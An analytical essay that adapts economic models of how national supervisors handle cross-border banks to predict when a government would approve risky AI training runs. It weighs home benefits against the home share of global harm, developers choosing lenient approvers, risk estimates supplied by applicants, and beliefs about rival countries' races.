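Economists have modeled how a national supervisor chooses when to step in at a weak bank that operates in several countries. A national approver faces a similar decision, and with a few changes the same reasoning can predict which training runs a government would approve against the interests of everyone else.

### Bank supervisors and losses abroad

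In a model by Beck, Todorov and Wagner (2013), in *Supervising Cross-Border Banks*, a bank has invested 1 unit of money. If the supervisor closes the bank now, it recovers the 1. If the bank stays open and its investment succeeds, the investment pays 1.085. If the investment fails, the money is gone and the wider economy loses another 0.5. With λ as the probability of success, the supervisor should keep the bank open only if

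λ × 1.085 − (1 − λ) × 0.5 > 1

This requires a success probability of at least 94.6%, so the supervisor should step in once the risk of failure passes 5.4%.

A national supervisor does the same calculation but leaves out foreigners' gains and losses. Shareholders have the most to gain from keeping a weak bank open, because they collect the profit if it recovers, while depositors and the economy bear most of the loss if it fails. So the supervisor's bias depends on which of these groups is foreign. The table uses Beck and colleagues' figures for a bank that gets 90% of its money from depositors.

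| Bank | Risk of failure at which the supervisor steps in |
|---|---|
| Entirely domestic | 5.4% |
| Half of deposits foreign | 7.5% |
| Half of loans and other assets foreign | 6.4% |
| Half of shares foreign | 2.8% |

A national supervisor is therefore too lenient when foreigners bear the losses and too strict when they own the bank. If the foreign share is the same for deposits, assets and equity, the supervisor counts the same fraction of every gain and loss, and the bias disappears.

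Beck and colleagues tested these predictions on 55 banks in 15 countries where governments intervened between 2007 and 2009. They measured each bank's health three days before the intervention by the price of insuring its debt against default. A high price meant the supervisor had waited until the bank was very weak. The price was 0.8% to 1% lower for each additional percentage point of foreign ownership, and 0.8% to 1.3% higher for each additional point of foreign deposits or assets. Iceland's three big banks, which had mostly domestic owners but many foreign depositors and borrowers, were among the four with the highest prices.

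All three effects are in the direction the model predicts, but the evidence is modest. The researchers can detect the links only when they control for bank size, state ownership and other factors. The sample also includes JP Morgan Chase and Wells Fargo, which received government capital in October 2008 along with other large American banks, so the timing is poor evidence of how a supervisor judged either one. Beck and colleagues also acknowledge that Iceland's supervisors may have acted late partly because they were weak.

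### A formula for training exemptions

Suppose a national approver is deciding whether to let a domestic developer carry out a large training run. Let V be the benefit to the home country, such as profits, tax revenue and military advantage. Let p be the probability that the run leads to serious harm, H the size of that harm worldwide, and s the share of it that the home country would suffer. An approver that cares only about its own country grants the exemption when

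V > p × s × H

The world as a whole should compare the benefits to all countries with the whole expected harm, p × H.

In an invented example, an AI training run would benefit the home country by 10 and other countries by 2, but it has a 1% chance of causing harm of 2,000. The expected harm is 20 and the total benefit is 12, so the world loses 8 on average if the run goes ahead.

| Share of harm at home (s) | Expected harm the approver counts | Decision | Highest risk it would accept |
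|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5 | Grants | 2% |
| 60% | 12 | Refuses | 0.83% |
| 83% | 16.7 | Refuses | 0.6% |
| 100% | 20 | Refuses | 0.5% |

The highest risk the world should accept is 0.6%, because 0.6% of the 2,000 harm equals the benefit of 12. The approver applies the same limit only when it suffers 83% of the harm, since it gets 83% of the benefit (10 out of 12). The same balance removes the bias in the banking model. An approver that would suffer all of the harm is slightly too strict, because it ignores the benefit to foreigners. It would also be less eager to approve a developer with mostly foreign shareholders, because their profits would not count toward V.

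An approver with a 60% share refuses the run at a risk of 1%. If the developer's evidence persuades it that the risk is only 0.5%, it counts an expected harm of 6 and grants the exemption. The world gains 2 if the new estimate is right, but still loses 8 if the risk is really 1%.

The formula assumes that officials completely ignore harm abroad, which is probably too cynical. There was no sign that officials did so in the 737 MAX case.

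### Developers that choose their approver

The developer in the example stays where it is, but one with data centers in several countries might be able to choose where to train. Carmakers could similarly choose which country's regulator approved their cars under the EU's system. A country with a small population would bear only a small share of a worldwide harm but could earn a lot from hosting a data center, so its approver would have a strong reason to approve.

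*Multinational Banks and Supranational Supervision* (Calzolari, Colliard and Lóránth, 2019) models how a bank responds when a central supervisor replaces national ones. The bank can run its foreign business as a branch, which its home supervisor monitors, or as a subsidiary, which the host country's supervisor monitors. It may turn a subsidiary into a branch, or leave the country, if the central supervisor would monitor subsidiaries more closely than the host country did, and it may turn a branch into a subsidiary if the central supervisor would monitor them less. Whenever the bank switches between the two in the model, it is monitored no more than before, and sometimes less.

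Centralizing supervision can backfire if a bank responds by turning a branch into a subsidiary, which raises the expected public cost of supervising and rescuing it. National supervision would have been better in that case, because a tough host-country supervisor would have discouraged the switch.

These are predictions from theory, but banks do restructure in ways that change who supervises them. The Nordic bank Nordea turned its subsidiaries in Denmark, Finland and Norway into branches in January 2017. It later announced that it would move its headquarters from Sweden to Finland, which would put it under the central supervisor, the ECB. So firms don't always restructure to avoid central supervision.

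Firms can also exploit agreements that leave some countries out. Consuelo Silva points out that when two countries supervise a bank jointly, the bank can shift risk to its units in other countries. She thinks this could explain why joint supervision makes smaller international banks safer but not the largest ones. A moratorium that let each government grant exemptions would have a similar weakness if even one country with enough computing power were much more lenient than the others.

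### A catastrophe that would also destroy the approving country

An AI system that escaped human control could kill people everywhere, including the officials who approved it. It seems odd to worry that a government would discount harm to foreigners when its own country would be destroyed too.

In the formula, this objection makes H enormous but leaves s far below 100%. If everyone died, the United States, with about 4% of the world's population, would suffer about 4% of the deaths. If the worldwide harm in the example were 1,000,000 instead of 2,000, an approver with a 4% share would count 40,000 of it. At a 1% risk, the expected harm at home would be 400, against a benefit of 10, so even a completely selfish government would refuse approval.

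So the objection is largely right about risks that officials recognize as substantial. But the selfish approver would still accept some very small risks that the world should not, because its limit is one in 4,000 (0.025%) and the world's should be about one in 83,000. The objection is also weak for disasters that would mainly harm other countries, such as a cyberattack on foreign hospitals.

### Risk estimates that come from the applicant

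A government that fears catastrophe can still approve a dangerous training run if it believes the risk is low enough, and the developer will usually supply most of the evidence. Regulators could at least partly check Boeing's figure for pilots' reaction times and the German banks' estimates of default risk, because pilots can fly simulators and some borrowers default every year.

An approver can't learn the risk of a catastrophe from a small number of safe training runs. Suppose it grants 20 exemptions, each with a 1% risk. The chance of no catastrophe is 82%. If the risk were 0.5%, as the developers had said, the chance would be 90%. Twenty safe runs would be very weak evidence of which figure was right, though they would probably make the approver more confident.

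Experts disagree too much to settle the matter. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys of more than 2,700 researchers in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe. These estimates concern advanced AI as a whole, so a developer could accept the 10% figure and still argue that its own training run would add almost nothing to it. That might be correct for any single run, but a hundred developers could each make the same argument, and their runs together could add much more risk.

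With outside assessors, developers would no longer estimate their own risk. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses a scenario in which third parties estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. In the scenario, this cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%, though both figures are the scenario writers' judgments. Even independent assessors would have little data, because the events in question have never happened.

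### The belief that a rival will train anyway

The approver may also believe that refusing would not make its country much safer. Let r be the risk that would remain if it refused, because a foreign rival would carry out a similar run instead. It now counts only the risk that its own approval adds:

V > (p − r) × s × H

The approver with a 60% share of the harm refused the run when the risk was 1%. If it thinks there is an even chance that an equally dangerous foreign run would replace this one, r falls to 0.5%, the harm it counts falls from 12 to 6, and it grants the exemption. If it is certain that the foreign run would replace this one, the harm it counts falls to zero, however large H is.

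*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) reaches this result in a model of two countries racing to deploy human-level AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that development costs 10 and the first country to deploy has a 20% chance of causing a disaster that costs each country 1,000. If there is no disaster, that country wins a prize worth 100. The leader's expected payoff is 80 − 200 − 10, or −130. The follower gets no prize but suffers from the same disaster, so its expected payoff is −200. Each country would rather lead, even though the leader loses on average. If the disaster cost 10,000, the payoffs would be −1,930 and −2,000. Leading would still be better by 70, because the expected cost of the disaster is the same for both countries.

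A country that considers itself more careful than its rival has an even stronger reason to go first. If the approver thinks the domestic run has a 1% risk and the rival's would have 1.5%, then p − r is negative, and approval seems to make the world safer. The worse the approver expects a catastrophe to be, the more willing it then is to grant the exemption. Any government would find it convenient to believe that it is more careful than its rival, and both rivals can believe this at once.

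This reasoning is weakest in assuming that the domestic run would replace the foreign one. If both runs went ahead, each would add its own risk, and refusing the domestic run would remove nearly the full 1%. In Tan's model the race ends when one country deploys, so only one country creates the danger. That may be a fair description of a race to a decisive advantage, but it poorly describes two companies that each train a new model every few months.

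The comparison also leaves out the option that neither country goes ahead, which would give each zero instead of −130 or −200. Roussel and colleagues include this option and find that if both countries fear losing control of AI strongly enough, it is in each one's own interest to pause whatever the other does. If the fear is weak, both race. In between, under some conditions each country would pause if it trusted the other to do the same, and under others the leading country pauses while the one behind tries to overtake it.

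The two models are therefore less opposed than they seem. Tan describes a race already under way, in which each side treats the other's next move as fixed, while Roussel and colleagues describe countries still deciding whether to race. A moratorium with reliable inspections would make the second description more accurate. But if each government could exempt its own developers, each country's approver would have to guess how lenient the other was, and could cite the other's exemptions to justify its own.

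The belief in a determined rival may also be wrong. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the United States and China are not really in such a race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race too, which could make the belief come true. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

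It is hard to say how much rivalry matters compared with the discount for harm to others. Gan tries to separate the two for three competing AI companies. The contest for commercial leadership explains about 65% of the extra catastrophe risk from racing in his main scenario, and 44% in a scenario with a lower starting risk. The rest comes from each company counting only part of the danger it creates. These percentages are illustrations rather than measurements, because Gan chose the strength of the contest to make the companies race at a speed he had assumed. They also describe companies, whereas a government may care more about military power than market share.

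### Blame and retaliation

An approver has some reasons to refuse. An official who approves a training run gets almost none of the benefit but could lose their career if it goes wrong. Carpenter's model of drug approval includes a similar concern for reputation, which may also explain why the FAA quickly grounded Boeing aircraft in 2024.

Fear of blame works best at making officials cautious about accidents that their government would survive. Tan makes a related point that legal liability can deter a developer beforehand, but nobody could enforce it after an existential catastrophe. Officials can also be blamed for refusing approval. If they turned down a domestic company and a foreign one announced a breakthrough a month later, critics could blame them immediately, even though no accident had happened.

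Other governments could also retaliate. The approver in the earlier example, which would suffer 25% of the harm, came out ahead by 5. If its decision led another government to approve an equally dangerous run, the approver would count another 5 of expected harm at home, which would cancel its gain. Trade sanctions or a cut in chip supplies could have the same effect. An approver that expected either response would refuse some runs it would otherwise allow.

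But the threat has to be believable, and punishing a large country is expensive. In this example, the run brings foreigners an expected harm of 15 and a benefit of 2, a net loss of 13. If 13 countries share that loss equally, each loses 1. Even if sanctions were certain to stop the run, no country would have reason to give up more than 1 in trade to impose them unless the others agreed to share the cost.
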